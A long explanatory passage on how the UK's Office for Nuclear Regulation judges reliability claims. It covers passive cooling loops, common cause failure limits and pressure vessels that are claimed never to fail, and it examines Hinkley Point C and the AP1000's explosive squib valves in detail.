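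Testing alone could never establish a failure rate of one in a million. It would take about 3,000 successful tests in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a loop fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. A company that tested a loop once a year for 60 years without a failure could show only that the loop fails on fewer than about 5 per cent of demands.

In the 2014 edition, ONR has four principles for reliability claims, ERL.1 to ERL.4. Under ERL.1, the company must take account of how new the equipment is, how much relevant experience exists, and any uncertainty about operating conditions, physical data or design methods. Novelty therefore reduces the reliability a company can claim, even if nobody has found a fault. Under ERL.2, the company must also explain how it will achieve the claimed reliability in practice, and its analysis must cover design mistakes as well as random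 breakdowns.

ERL.3 is the preference for automatic equipment when protection has to be fast and reliable. In the draft, ONR adds that operators of a power reactor should not normally have to intervene in a critical safety function for about 30 minutes after a fault. ERL.4 covers equipment used in everyday operation that also helps with safety, such as the normal cooling pumps. If the company relies on this equipment to make an accident less frequent, it should allow a margin for uncertainty, because such equipment is usually more complex than a dedicated safety system and built to less rigorous standards.

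Passive systems often lack failure data altogether. Paragraph 191 of the 2014 edition tells inspectors what to expect instead:

- a comprehensive examination of the relevant science and engineering
- a review of precedents in comparable circumstances
- an assessment by an independent third party where warranted, for example for complex equipment
- periodic reviews of new information and practice

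Two research teams used a figure of one in ten million for natural circulation in favourable conditions. That figure would be hard to defend to inspectors because neither team calculated it. A claim of one in 1,000 for each loop would be much easier to support.

The draft reduces most of this to a few sentences under EDS.1. ONR still mentions novelty, experience and uncertainty. Where the data are doubtful, the company should examine the evidence and its limitations and record the result in the safety case. The draft drops the four-part list, including the independent assessment. A good inspector would probably ask for much the same things, but the principles would no longer list them.

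Companies can reduce the burden of proof by claiming less reliability. ONR says a knowledgeable inspection of the design may be enough if the claimed failure rate is generously pessimistic. If the claim has little or no pessimism, ONR expects a recognised formal technique, such as listing every way each part can fail and what would follow, and an independent check of the result. So a company that suspects its loops would fail once in 10,000 demands might sensibly claim one failure in 100, if the plant would still be safe enough at that rate.

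Engineers usually deal with uncertainty in two ways. When they analyse the design basis, they make cautious assumptions about things like air temperature. When they estimate overall risk, they use the most realistic values they can and examine how much the answer might vary. In the draft, ONR adds that companies may need to consider the combined effect of several cautious assumptions. In 2014, ONR also warned inspectors not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation just to meet a target, since a small change to an estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe. The draft's section on risk levels omits this useful advice.

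### The limit on identical backups

If each loop fails once in 1,000 demands, and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The plant's two loops have the same design and lose heat to the same surroundings. The designers also used one computer model for both, so an error in it could make both too weak. Any of these shared features could lead to a common cause failure that disables both loops.

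In 2014, ONR said that a company should not normally claim a common cause failure rate lower than one in 100,000 demands. ONR judged this to be the best figure that available data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system. For complex or new systems, it suggested one in 10,000 or even one in 1,000. In exceptional circumstances, it might accept a lower rate if the company had a strong case.

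The limit of one in 100,000 is equivalent to assuming that one in every 100 failures of a loop has a cause that also disables the other loop (1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000), so it is less severe than it may look. The table shows how the limit affects the example if normal cooling still fails once in ten years.

| Assumption | Chance that the protection fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| The loops fail independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |
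| ONR's normal limit for a simple system | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A limit of 1 in 10,000 for a new design | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The new design plus an independent pumped system that fails once in 100 demands | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A third identical loop would reduce the calculated chance of failure to one in a billion, but the company could still claim only one in 100,000. If the loops were so novel that ONR allowed only one in 1,000, even the second loop would add nothing to the claim. A fairly ordinary pump would help far more, because it works differently and is less likely to fail for the same reason. When common causes prevent a system from being reliable enough, ONR asks for at least two independent safety measures that use different kinds of equipment and are kept apart. The best design here therefore includes an active measure as well as the passive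 loops.

Under this limit, the BWRX-300 estimate of one failure in four million demands for three identical loops would need an exceptionally strong case.

A second loop is still valuable, because ONR expects the main means of performing a Category A function to survive any single random failure. Two loops may not be enough, because if the operator takes one out of service for maintenance while the reactor is running, a single failure in the other leaves no cooling. The company would need a third loop, or a rule allowing maintenance only when the reactor does not need the loops.

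In the draft principle on common cause failure, EDS.5, ONR says that the possibility of a common cause limits a system's reliability, however many identical parts it has, and that high claims are credible only with measures such as different designs and physical separation. This explains the problem better than the 2014 text did, but it gives no figure for the limit. An inspector facing a claim of one in a million for two identical loops would have no number to cite, and the company would not have to show that its circumstances were exceptional. ONR could put a figure in its more detailed guides, but a limit in the principles is harder to overlook.

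### What the draft relaxes for passive systems

The draft says at the start of its engineering chapter that the principles in the section on safety systems apply to both active and passive ones. ONR allows that some principles, which it does not name, may not apply to passive systems, or may apply in a more limited way, because of those systems' "inherent features".

Principles on software, backup electricity and the choice of variable that triggers cooling do not apply to a cooling loop with no valve, signal or power supply. Several of them still apply to a loop that starts when a valve opens. Its designers have to show that the trigger will detect the fault, that operators can tell whether the valve has opened, and that the valve will not open by accident.

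ONR seems to have less reason to relax the principles on reliability, common cause failure or single failures, because these cover the weaknesses of natural circulation. The same is true of the principle that safety systems should reveal their internal faults when they occur. A pump that stops usually sets off an alarm, but a blockage in an idle loop may go undetected for years. A system with no moving parts may therefore need this kind of monitoring more, although a company might argue that it doesn't need it.

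The draft is stricter elsewhere. It adds the failure of passive systems to ONR's list of things that an estimate of overall risk should cover. The 2014 list did not mention passive systems, although ONR did not present it as complete. The addition makes it harder for an analyst to assume that natural circulation always works. ONR would do well to be as clear about which principles it means to relax.

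### Why walls stay in the calculation

A calculation of unmitigated consequences excludes the safety measures but usually includes the walls. ONR calls this starting point the "unprotected plant", and the analyst uses it to work out how much protection the plant needs.

Suppose a radioactive source would produce a dose rate of 100 millisieverts an hour in the next room without shielding, and a concrete wall reduces this to 0.1. A broken ventilation fan leaves the wall intact, so an analyst who left the wall out of the calculation for that fault would overstate the direct radiation a thousandfold. The company might then install expensive protection against a dose rate that the broken fan cannot cause.

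In *Safety systems*, ONR sets three conditions for crediting shielding. The company must guarantee that the shielding is present, show that the fault being considered cannot damage it, and show that it protects people simply by being there. Because of the second condition, credit depends on the fault. A shielding wall counts when a fan breaks, but when a crane drops a heavy load on the wall, it counts only if the company can show that it would survive.

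A natural circulation loop does not meet the last condition, so the analyst can leave its steel pipes in place but has to assume that they remove no heat. The overflow pipe is harder to classify because it has no moving parts but works only if it is clear and leads to a tank with enough room. ONR treats an overflow and catch tank as a safety system, so the cautious course is to ignore the pipe's effect at this stage and credit it later, with evidence of its reliability.

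When it is unclear whether a feature is a safety system or just a favourable circumstance, ONR recommends the cautious option of treating it as a safety system. This makes the plant look more dangerous at first, but the analyst can include the feature's benefit afterwards. Working in this order also forces the analyst to check whether the feature shares a weakness with the other safety systems, which could go unnoticed if the starting figures already included its benefit.

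To claim credit for a shielding wall, a company has to guarantee that the shielding is present. Its staff have to control who may drill through the wall or remove blocks, inspect it for cracks, and check that nobody brings in a stronger radiation source. The company should also treat the wall's collapse as a fault in its own right, unless it can meet the much higher standard of proof for ruling that failure out.

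### How far inspectors check

Inspectors check only a sample of the safety case, so they must choose what to examine closely. In the draft, ONR includes novelty and uncertainty among the factors to consider. The two loops would be an obvious choice because they are new, important and hard to test. An inspector might examine the comparison between the model and the rig in detail and look only briefly at the pipe supports.

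Companies can grade their own evidence in the same way, but they should not treat ignorance as a sign of low risk. In 2014, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) said that if a company cannot show that a radiological hazard is absent, it should assume a hazard of an appropriate size and justify the choice.

If an inspector checked 20 calculations at random and found no mistakes, as many as one in seven of the rest could still be wrong. Checking the most important calculations is a better use of time, though the inspector learns less about the others. For those, the Office for Nuclear Regulation depends heavily on the company's own checks.

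ONR says that one engineer usually does a calculation, a second checks it, and a third confirms that both were competent and that the result fits the rest of the design. The second engineer can check the original line by line or work out the answer by another method. ONR considers using another method stronger, because someone who checks only the arithmetic may miss a mistaken approach. It adds that further layers of checking can do harm, since each person may feel less responsible for the result.

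ONR wants inspectors involved early, because a company has normally fixed the detailed design by the time it submits its pre-construction safety report, and changing the height of a cooling loop would then be expensive. But ONR warns that too many detailed questions about a rough concept can disrupt the work. Inspectors should also avoid giving the impression that they have approved a design when they have only discussed it.

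In June 2026, the month before it published the draft principles, ONR replaced two older guides on safety cases with a single new one, TAG-001. ONR said this removed unnecessary complexity, duplication and detail, in response to the Fingleton taskforce's call for a fundamental reset of how companies develop safety cases. It wrote the guide alongside its work on the new principles and said simpler safety cases should make new nuclear plants quicker and cheaper to build without weakening safety standards.

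Shorter guidance could help if it lets inspectors spend more time on the evidence that matters, but it also leaves more to their experience. The draft principles omit the points that two identical systems rarely justify a claim better than one in 100,000, and that an independent assessment is worth asking for when a complex system has no failure data. An inspector using the draft to assess the two loops would have to know both already.

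## Claims that a failure can be ruled out

A reactor can have several cooling systems but only one pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water. If the vessel of a large reactor burst, the emergency systems might not be able to keep the fuel covered with water. The company therefore tries to show that the vessel is so unlikely to burst that the design does not have to allow for it. ONR calls this a highest reliability claim, the strongest claim a company can make about something that could physically break.

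### What the claim covers

ONR's 2014 edition has three principles for metal components of this kind. Under EMC.1, the evidence must support a judgement that the component is as free from defects as possible and would tolerate any that remain. EMC.2 calls for a comprehensive examination of the relevant science and engineering, including precedents. EMC.3 calls for evidence that the component is sound enough for the most demanding situations in the safety case.

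In the draft, ONR combines these into one principle and adds another, ECS.5, which is not limited to metal. Both editions cover gross failure, such as a vessel bursting or a pipe breaking in two, rather than small leaks. In 2014 ONR said that a minor failure of such a component should not have significant radiological consequences.

According to ECS.5, companies typically make these claims only for "robust passive structures or components", notably the parts of a reactor that contain the high-pressure coolant. ONR does not give the reasons, but they are fairly clear. Engineers have studied for decades how steel vessels break, and most types of failure develop slowly enough for an inspection to give warning. A natural circulation loop is also passive, but trapped gas can stop it without damaging anything. In 2014, ONR thought it very unlikely that any non-metallic component could qualify,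 partly because many plastics and similar materials can break with little warning.

### Why ONR would rather a design did without one

ONR says in its guide for inspectors, *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), that it "does not seek or encourage" safety cases that claim a failure can be ruled out. If the claim is wrong, there may be no further barrier that works. A company should make the claim only when the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, or when it cannot show that they would be acceptable. It should not use the claim to avoid analysing the consequences.

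The evidence also has to reach a minimum standard, whatever it costs. ALARP can require a company to improve on that standard but cannot excuse a weaker case. If the evidence falls short and there is no practical way left to improve it, ONR (2014) expects the company to go back and consider what would happen if the component failed.

Claimed failure rates are also credible only down to a limit. In 2014, ONR said that a rate much lower than 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million a year is not plausible for a pressure vessel. For a single pipe weld, the range is 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. But a plant has many welds, and their risks add up. If 100 welds each failed at a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, one of them would fail about once in a million years. ONR therefore advises against claiming that failure can be ruled out for large numbers of welds. The draft's section on metal components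 omits these figures, although the 2024 guide repeats the ones for vessels and welds.

Even 1 in 10 million may be only just good enough. For all accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more, the highest total frequency ONR normally tolerates is 1 in 100,000 a year. ONR's guide notes that a gross failure could release up to 100 times as much radioactive material as that level implies, and that the frequency should then be 100 times lower:

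1/100,000 ÷ 100 = 1/10,000,000 per year

So for the worst releases, the rate a company needs is close to the lowest it can plausibly claim, even before counting any other accident at the site.

### Two routes to practical elimination

A related principle in the draft, KP.3, covers whole accident sequences, the chains of events that lead from a first fault to a release. Under KP.3, a company should demonstrate the "practical elimination" of any sequence that could cause a large or early release. ONR defines a large release as one that would require off-site protective action, such as evacuation, with no limit on its duration or area. An early release happens before the necessary protective action can take effect.

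A company can show that the sequence is physically impossible, which is inherent safety applied to a chain of events. The company has to identify the physical fact that prevents the sequence and show that it will remain true. For example, a large release would be impossible if a site held so little radioactive material that nobody would need to leave home even if all of it escaped. The company would then need to control how much material came onto the site, but would not need to estimate the probability of an accident.

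Otherwise, the company has to show "with a high degree of confidence" that its safety measures make the sequence extremely unlikely. A calculated frequency of once in a billion years would be low enough, but it would not provide that confidence if nobody had tested the model behind it. ONR asks for evidence of extremely low frequencies and for suitable safety measures at Levels 1 to 4 of defence in depth. It also wants both probabilistic arguments and deterministic ones, which rely on engineering rules and margins instead of estimates of likelihood. KP.3 gives no figure for "extremely unlikely", and ONR accepts that such a demonstration may be disproportionate for some facilities.

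Steel can break, so the claim that a vessel will not burst belongs on the second route. ECS.5 has nearly the same wording, calling for evidence that, with a high degree of confidence, the component is extremely unlikely to fail. But the two principles are not fully consistent, since KP.3 calls for measures at four levels of defence, while companies make highest reliability claims because the later levels might be inadequate. ONR does not say how to resolve this. Presumably the evidence for prevention has to be strong enough to make up for the missing protection.

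### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose *n* vessels each run for a year and none of them bursts. If each has a probability *p* of bursting in a year, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To find the highest rate that is still consistent with this record at 95 per cent confidence, set the chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10 million a year would therefore take about 30 million vessel-years without a failure. ONR puts the world's experience of water-cooled reactors at about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2015. Even if no vessel had burst in that time, the record would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 5,000 a year. A fleet of 500 reactors would take about 60,000 years to accumulate the remaining vessel-years.

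The calculation also assumes that all vessel-years are alike. A new vessel may come from a different factory or use a larger piece of steel than the vessels in the record, and an old one may have become more brittle.

Ordinary industrial pressure vessels have a much longer record. *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) puts their demonstrated failure rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. The nuclear claim is for a rate 100 times lower, so the company has to justify the difference with evidence about the particular vessel.

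### Building the case from separate strands

ONR lists 16 kinds of evidence for EMC.3, from the choice of design to the control of repairs. The draft's version of EMC.3 omits the list. Most of the evidence falls into five strands, and each strand has weaknesses that another can partly make up for.

| Strand | Typical evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | A steel with a long history of use, and tests of its strength and resistance to cracking | The test pieces may differ from the steel deep inside the vessel |
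| Manufacture | Approved procedures, outside inspectors and detailed records | The records may be wrong |
| Inspection | Ultrasonic and other examinations, in the factory and during service | Inspectors may miss a crack or fail to report it |
| Fracture analysis | A calculation of the largest crack the vessel could tolerate | The answer depends on the assumed stresses and material properties |
| Monitoring | Records of pressure and temperature, and tests of steel samples exposed to radiation | It may not cover a form of damage that nobody expected |

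Bullough and colleagues, reporting the findings of a British expert group, recommend that the case for ruling out a failure have several "legs", each based on a conceptually different argument. They call this "conceptual defence in depth" because it replaces the physical barriers that the design cannot provide.

A pressure test, which fills the vessel with water at high pressure, is a good check on the strength of the steel and the thickness of the walls. But ONR does not accept it as a significant argument that there are no cracks, because a vessel could pass the test with a crack that grows later. The test could even make an existing crack slightly worse.

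Fracture analysis connects several of the strands. Steel has a property called toughness, its resistance to the growth of a crack. For a simple crack in fairly brittle conditions,

critical crack size ∝ (toughness ÷ stress)²

Engineers compare this critical size with the largest crack that inspectors could miss, plus any growth expected during the vessel's life. The ratio of the critical size to this total is the defect size margin. ONR looks for a margin of at least 2 at the end of the vessel's life, a target that comes from studies for the Sizewell B inquiry.

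In an example with invented figures, a vessel could tolerate a crack 60 millimetres deep. Inspectors can reliably find any crack deeper than 15 millimetres, and a crack might grow by 5 millimetres over the vessel's life, so a missed crack could reach 20 millimetres. The margin is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. New tests then show that radiation will reduce the steel's toughness by 30 per cent. That reduction cuts the tolerable depth by about half, to 29 millimetres, and the margin to about 1.5.

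The vessel would still not break, because the largest crack inspectors could have missed is well below the critical size. The company could restore the margin to 2 with an inspection method that reliably finds cracks about 10 millimetres deep. It might also reduce the stress, or keep the vessel warmer when it is under pressure, because warm steel is less likely to snap without stretching first.

ONR's guide says inspectors should check that every part of such a case is of very high quality and that no shortcoming could cause gross failure by itself. They should not look for perfection in every part.

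### The reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C

Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, will have two EPRs, a French design of pressurised water reactor. The first reactor's pressure vessel is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. The licensee, NNB GenCo, calls it a "high integrity component", meaning that the design does not provide for its failure and the company cannot show that the consequences of a failure would be tolerable.

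The French manufacturer, Framatome, released the vessel from its factory in November 2022 with 20 points about it still open. In July 2023, ONR told NNB GenCo that it would need formal consent before installing the vessel. According to ONR's report on that decision, *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the installation itself mainly posed a lifting hazard, for which ONR would probably not have required consent.

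The inspectors were mainly concerned about the vessel's quality because there had been quality shortfalls at the factory. Japan Steel Works, which makes large steel forgings, had also found irregularities in its manufacturing records for some nuclear components, and inspectors needed to know whether these affected the vessel. Some of the work to support the company's claims was unfinished. ONR also wanted to publish the basis for its confidence in such an important component.

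NNB GenCo had made seven relevant commitments, most of them before it received its site licence in 2012. It had promised to test the steel's toughness, both where radiation would reach it and where it would not, and to set a lower limit for the results. It also had to provide evidence of the steel's chemical composition, justify the toughness of the finished forgings, and show that its inspection methods worked. An independent reviewer had to examine part of a French code that the safety case relied on.

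Inspectors also went through the findings from ONR's Generic Design Assessment of the EPR. In this type of assessment, ONR reviews a reactor design in stages before a company proposes it for a particular site. The table shows the status of these findings when ONR's project inspector recommended consent.

| What inspectors checked | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Points still open after the vessel left the factory | 20 | Six remained open |
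| Findings from the design assessment due by installation | 64 | ONR had agreed to defer 15 and was satisfied with the rest |
| The company's commitments | 7 | All closed |
| Issues ONR had raised about the vessel since 2018 | 9 | One remained open |

The remaining issue concerned the strength of the "safe ends", short pieces that the factory welds to the vessel's nozzles so that workers on site do not have to join two different metals. During the assessment, inspectors found another shortfall, which they judged minor, in the case for these parts. They accepted that neither issue had to be resolved before installation. They also accepted the six open points, because the remaining work would mostly provide extra confirmation and the company would finish it before testing the plant at high temperature.

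ONR gave its consent, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2024) reported on 4 December that the vessel was in place, the first installed in Britain for more than 30 years. Workers have since welded it in, and the second reactor's vessel reached the site in January 2026 (Dalton, 2026, *Second Reactor Pressure Vessel Arrives At Hinkley Point C From France*).

The decision shows that ONR can let work continue before the safety case is finished. This carries some risk, because replacing an installed vessel would be extremely expensive, which would give the company a strong incentive to argue that any bad result was tolerable. ONR relied on its judgement that the remaining work would not produce a bad result. Its report lists the independent tests prompted by the Japanese records as an area of focus but gives no results, so the public has to take ONR's conclusion largely on trust.

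Meeting British expectations can require reactor vendors to do more than follow the design code. *Developments in Structural Integrity Safety Cases for Highest Reliability Components* describes this as potentially onerous for vendors with established designs, who may have to add inspections and material tests and tighten their specifications.

### Defects that nobody knows about

A single hidden problem could undermine several strands of evidence. Suppose a factory's records overstate the toughness of a forging. The materials evidence is then wrong, and the fracture analysis sets the limit on crack size too high. Inspectors choose a method that finds every crack above that limit. The three strands appear to agree because they all depend on the same false toughness value.

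Serious defects have gone undetected for decades. In 2012, inspectors found thousands of cracks in the steel reactor vessel of Doel 3, a Belgian plant that had entered service 30 years earlier. They then found similar cracks at its sister plant, Tihange 2. Hydrogen trapped in the steel during manufacture had caused the cracks. ONR says that the original factory inspections could have detected them and should have reported them, and that nobody has explained why they did not.

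In 1996, inspectors at Sizewell A, an older British station, found cracks up to 25 millimetres deep and 4.4 metres long in boiler shells 57 millimetres thick. The cracks had formed during heat treatment in the early 1960s. The inspectors had first checked a different set of welds, where they thought cracking was more likely.

The problem also affects how analysts add up the evidence. Bullough and colleagues suggest giving each leg of the argument a "worth" and adding the values together, with a total above seven corresponding to a failure rate below 1 in 10 million a year. The scale appears to be logarithmic, so adding values is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Legs worth 3, 2 and 2 would give

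1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

This is correct only if the legs are independent. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden flaw had made all three legs worthless, and a vessel with that flaw had a 1 in 100 chance of bursting each year, the flaw alone would add a risk of 1 in a million a year, ten times the claimed rate.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines the same difficulty in safety cases for software. Bloomfield and Littlewood think different arguments for one claim are unlikely to be fully independent. In one of their examples, test results would give 99 per cent confidence in a system if the assumptions behind the tests were true, but the analyst is only 99 per cent sure of those assumptions, so the remaining doubt could be about 2 per cent instead of 1. More tests of the same kind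 could not guarantee a doubt below 1 per cent, because they would not make the assumptions more certain. A different kind of argument might help, but Bloomfield and Littlewood also point out that for more than a century physicists around the world overestimated how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

The best reply is that a good safety case allows for defects in the vessel. The fracture analysis starts from a crack that inspectors could have missed, so an unknown crack is dangerous only if it is larger than the assumed one or the steel is weaker than assumed. ONR tells inspectors to look for anything that affects more than one argument. It also expects examinations to use different methods and, where appropriate, different teams. It says some examinations should be "speculative", looking for damage that nobody has predicted. Direct tests on the steel can reveal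 that a record is false.

At Doel 3 and Sizewell A, later inspections found the cracks before the components failed in service. The owner of Sizewell A repaired the boilers. The Belgian regulator concluded that the affected reactors could tolerate their cracks and let them restart. However, Nuclear Engineering International reported that Germany wanted the reactors shut down again, after its Reactor Safety Commission had expressed doubts.

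Sizewell B is the only operating British reactor with a vessel of this type. After the Belgian discovery, ONR asked the station to review its manufacturing and inspection records. ONR (2013) reported a preliminary finding that Sizewell B's inspections could have detected such cracks and had found none. The station examined the vessel again during its ten-yearly inspection, and ONR (2016) was satisfied that there was no sign of the Belgian problem.

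These cases support the use of generous margins and repeated inspections, but the survival of a few defective components cannot establish a failure rate of 1 in 10 million a year. ONR accepts that no safety case can formally prove such a rate. The claim rests on engineering judgement, and ONR considers this figure to be roughly the lowest rate that such judgement can credibly support.

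## How inspectors tested the AP1000's passive safety claims

Westinghouse, a US company, designed the AP1000 pressurised water reactor to keep its fuel cool for 72 hours after a loss of cooling water, without pumps or operator action. UK inspectors assessed the design between 2007 and 2017. Gravity and natural circulation do most of the cooling, but it starts only when explosive charges open a set of valves. Some of the inspectors' longest-running questions were about these valves and the electronics that control when they fire.

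### The stages of Generic Design Assessment

Generic Design Assessment had four steps when Westinghouse entered it in 2007. Step 1 was preparatory. Inspectors then looked mainly at the vendor's safety claims in Step 2, the arguments for them in Step 3 and the detailed evidence in Step 4. ONR has since reduced the process to three steps: initiation, fundamental assessment and detailed assessment.

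A vendor that completes the process receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation. The confirmation means ONR is confident that the design can be built and operated safely in Britain, but it does not authorise construction. A company that wants to build the reactor still needs a site licence and ONR's consent.

Westinghouse finished Step 4 in 2011 with only an interim confirmation, which listed 51 issues the company had to resolve before any safety-related construction could begin. It then paused the process until 2014. According to ONR's *New Nuclear Reactors* (2017), the whole assessment took 29,000 days of regulatory effort, and inspectors assessed 3,300 documents and asked 2,003 questions.

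Westinghouse's first British safety report, in December 2008, relied heavily on a document written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2009, ONR's predecessor reminded the company that this document did not address British requirements, and asked for a case showing that risks would be as low as reasonably practicable. The final consolidated version arrived on 30 March 2011, too late for Step 4. Some of the 51 issues therefore reflected missing evidence rather than a known defect in the reactor.

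### How the reactor cools itself

If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses water, the passive cooling system works roughly as follows:

1. Cold water flows into the reactor from two tanks above it, and compressed nitrogen pushes in more from two others.
2. As the level in the first pair of tanks falls, the control system opens a series of valves that release steam and lower the pressure in the reactor. Electric motors open the first three stages, and explosive charges open the fourth.
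3. Once the pressure is low enough, more explosive charges open the pipes from a large tank inside the containment building, and its water drains into the reactor by gravity.
4. When that tank runs low, a final set of explosive valves lets water that has collected at the bottom of the building flow back to the fuel.
5. Steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel and runs back down. Air and water from a tank on the roof cool the outside of the vessel.

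The roof tank holds enough water for 72 hours. The 72-hour claim relies on sensors, control electronics, batteries and valves, but not on the plant's ordinary pumped systems.

This system is not passive under the 2014 definition and is partly passive under the 2026 draft. The same is true of any gravity-fed tank that drains only when an automatic valve opens.

The reactor has 12 explosive valves, called squib valves after the small igniter inside. ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017), the inspectors' final report on these valves, lists how many of each kind must open.

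| Purpose | Nominal bore | Number fitted | Number that must open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final stage of lowering the pressure | 350 mm | 4 | 3 |
| Draining the large tank into the reactor | 200 mm | 4 | 1 |
| Returning water from the bottom of the building | 200 mm | 4 | 1 |

Westinghouse claimed that a valve would fail to open on 5.8 of every 10,000 demands, or about once in 1,700. The final pressure-lowering stage fails if any two of its four valves fail. There are six possible pairs, so if failures were independent, the chance would be about

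6 × 0.00058² ≈ 0.000002

or one in 500,000. By the same reasoning, all four drain valves would fail together about once in nine trillion demands, which nobody could credibly claim for four identical devices. The 2014 edition's usual limit for a simple system, one common cause failure in 100,000 demands, is already five times worse than the figure for the pressure-lowering stage. Westinghouse's own safety report identified common cause failure of the squib valves as a significant contributor to the risk of core damage.

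### A valve that can open only once

In normal operation, a machined metal cap closes the end of a pipe inside the valve. To open it, the control system sends a current through a thin wire, which heats up and ignites a small explosive charge. This sets off a booster charge, whose gas bursts a disc and ignites a second booster. Gas from the boosters snaps a bolt holding up a piston, which drives down and shears off the cap. The valve holds the severed cap so that it cannot travel along the pipe. The smaller valves have two caps, and one piston removes both together.

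This arrangement has advantages for a passive plant because a solid cap does not leak the way a worn valve seat can, and the igniter needs little electrical power. But a valve that has fired cannot close again, and workers cannot check an installed valve by opening it.

ONR summarised its concerns in 2011 as issue GI-AP1000-ME-01. Westinghouse had supplied only limited arguments and evidence to justify choosing squib valves and fitting them into the plant, and to show that they would work. ONR's *Squib Valve Concept and Design Substantiation* set out seven actions.

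| Action | What ONR wanted in 2011 | What Westinghouse supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasons for choosing squib valves | A comparison of eight types of valve, with a shortlist of three |
| 2 | Proof that the valve's parts could do their jobs | Specifications, drawings and tests of the explosive unit, bolt and cap |
| 3 | Proof that pipes, supports and cables suited the valves | Stress calculations that included the force of firing |
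| 4 | An inspection plan for a 60-year plant | A maintenance manual and a programme based on US engineering codes |
| 5 | Answers to seven mechanical questions | Qualification tests, checks on suppliers, and a cover to keep debris out of the larger valves |
| 6 | Answers to a long list of questions about the explosives | Radiation and electrical tests, fire analysis and a comparison with space-industry standards |
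| 7 | Answers to questions about inspecting and testing the explosives | Limits on test currents, rules for damaged units and plans for sampling |

The actions required much more than proof that a valve would open. Under Action 1, Westinghouse had to show that it had considered alternatives to squib valves. It compared them with motor-operated and air-operated gate valves on reliability, development risk, cost and ease of testing, and ONR accepted its choice.

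Citing EKP.1, the inspector also expected evidence that the valve design was "inherently safe". This stretches the term well beyond ONR's own definition. The design had some useful features, such as caps with different bolt patterns so that workers could not fit one to the wrong kind of valve. But an explosive valve can fail to fire or fire by mistake, and nothing in Westinghouse's case made either physically impossible.

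### Looking after the valves

Westinghouse proposed inspecting the installed valves and firing samples of their explosive units elsewhere, instead of test-firing the valves in place. The US code it followed requires workers to examine every valve at least once every two years, and to take apart one of each size. They must take every valve apart within ten years. At each refuelling shutdown, every 18 to 24 months, workers would also remove and test a fifth of the explosive units. If a unit failed, they would replace all the others from the same batch, since these might share the defect.

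Such sampling can reveal a major problem but cannot establish the claimed reliability. It would take about 5,200 successful firings in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was no worse than 5.8 in 10,000. If each valve has one unit, testing a fifth of the 12 every 18 months would produce fewer than 100 firings in 60 years. Even if none failed, those firings would show only that the rate was below about 3 per cent. Results from other AP1000s would help, as long as their units were the same. ONR found that Westinghouse had not shown that testing a fifth was enough to support its reliability claim.

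Maintenance can also cause the failures it is meant to prevent. The same team might service several valves in succession and make the same mistake in each. ONR's human factors inspector found that Westinghouse had recognised this risk and analysed the individual tasks convincingly.

ONR also questioned the layout of the valves. In two rooms, one pair sat directly above another, so workers would have to lift out the upper pair to remove the lower. ONR did not think these complicated lifts kept the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Westinghouse replied that moving the valves might make the cooling less effective and would require redesign at disproportionate cost. ONR accepted this, partly because the containment structure restricted the space, but asked for other options. Westinghouse then proposed sliding a valve sideways onto a cradle and working on it in the same room.

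Operators in the control room cannot tell whether a piston is in its raised position, ready to fire. Westinghouse considered adding a sensor but argued that it would complicate the valve and require new qualification tests without making the valve more likely to open. ONR accepted regular inspections instead, with an extra one after a severe earthquake.

### Weak evidence for the explosive units

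Westinghouse had tested all three valve designs by 2017. Each test valve went through a sequence that ended with firing it, and the smaller valves also had to work after 72 hours under water. ONR was satisfied with the mechanical parts but much less satisfied with the evidence for the explosive units:

- Westinghouse had tested too few complete units and too few igniters, and had combined results from different batches.
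- It had calculated the temperature the units would experience in service without checking it against measurements.
- It had used heat to age the explosive quickly but had not shown that this matched real ageing.
- The design and manufacture of the igniters had changed after the tests.
- The manufacturer had moved its equipment to another site.

The manufacturer had also already made and stored the explosive material for future igniters, so it would start ageing before it went into a unit. There was probably not enough of it for a British plant, which would need a new batch. ONR accepted records from squib valves in other industries only as a baseline, because the AP1000 units differed from them.

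ONR had similar doubts about stray electrical currents, which might fire a valve by mistake. Westinghouse had exposed a single explosive unit to electromagnetic interference. The unit did not fire, but the test did not measure the safety margin. US military guidance calls for many more samples and a margin of at least 20 decibels, meaning the largest stray current should be no more than a tenth of the highest current known not to fire the igniter.

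Some of Westinghouse's limits for handling the units also lacked a good basis. In its safety case, Westinghouse let workers check the wiring with a current of up to 0.5 amps, although the specification for the units limited the resistance test to 0.01 amps. It told workers to return any unit that fell more than about half an inch, but could not explain how it had chosen that height.

ONR nevertheless closed the issue in March 2017. It judged that Westinghouse had met good practice for the concept and detailed design, and that the evidence was sufficient for this stage. Westinghouse had also committed to working on the shortfalls with a future licensee. Many of the remaining tests could not be done yet because they had to use units from the batch and factory that would supply the British plant.

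That is a good reason to repeat the tests, but a weaker one for accepting so few. Westinghouse could have tested more units without knowing where in Britain the reactor would be built. The decision did not establish the failure rate of 5.8 in 10,000, and it makes sense only if inspectors judged that a reliable valve of this kind was achievable and that a licensee would have time to prove it.

### A safety device that would have increased the risk

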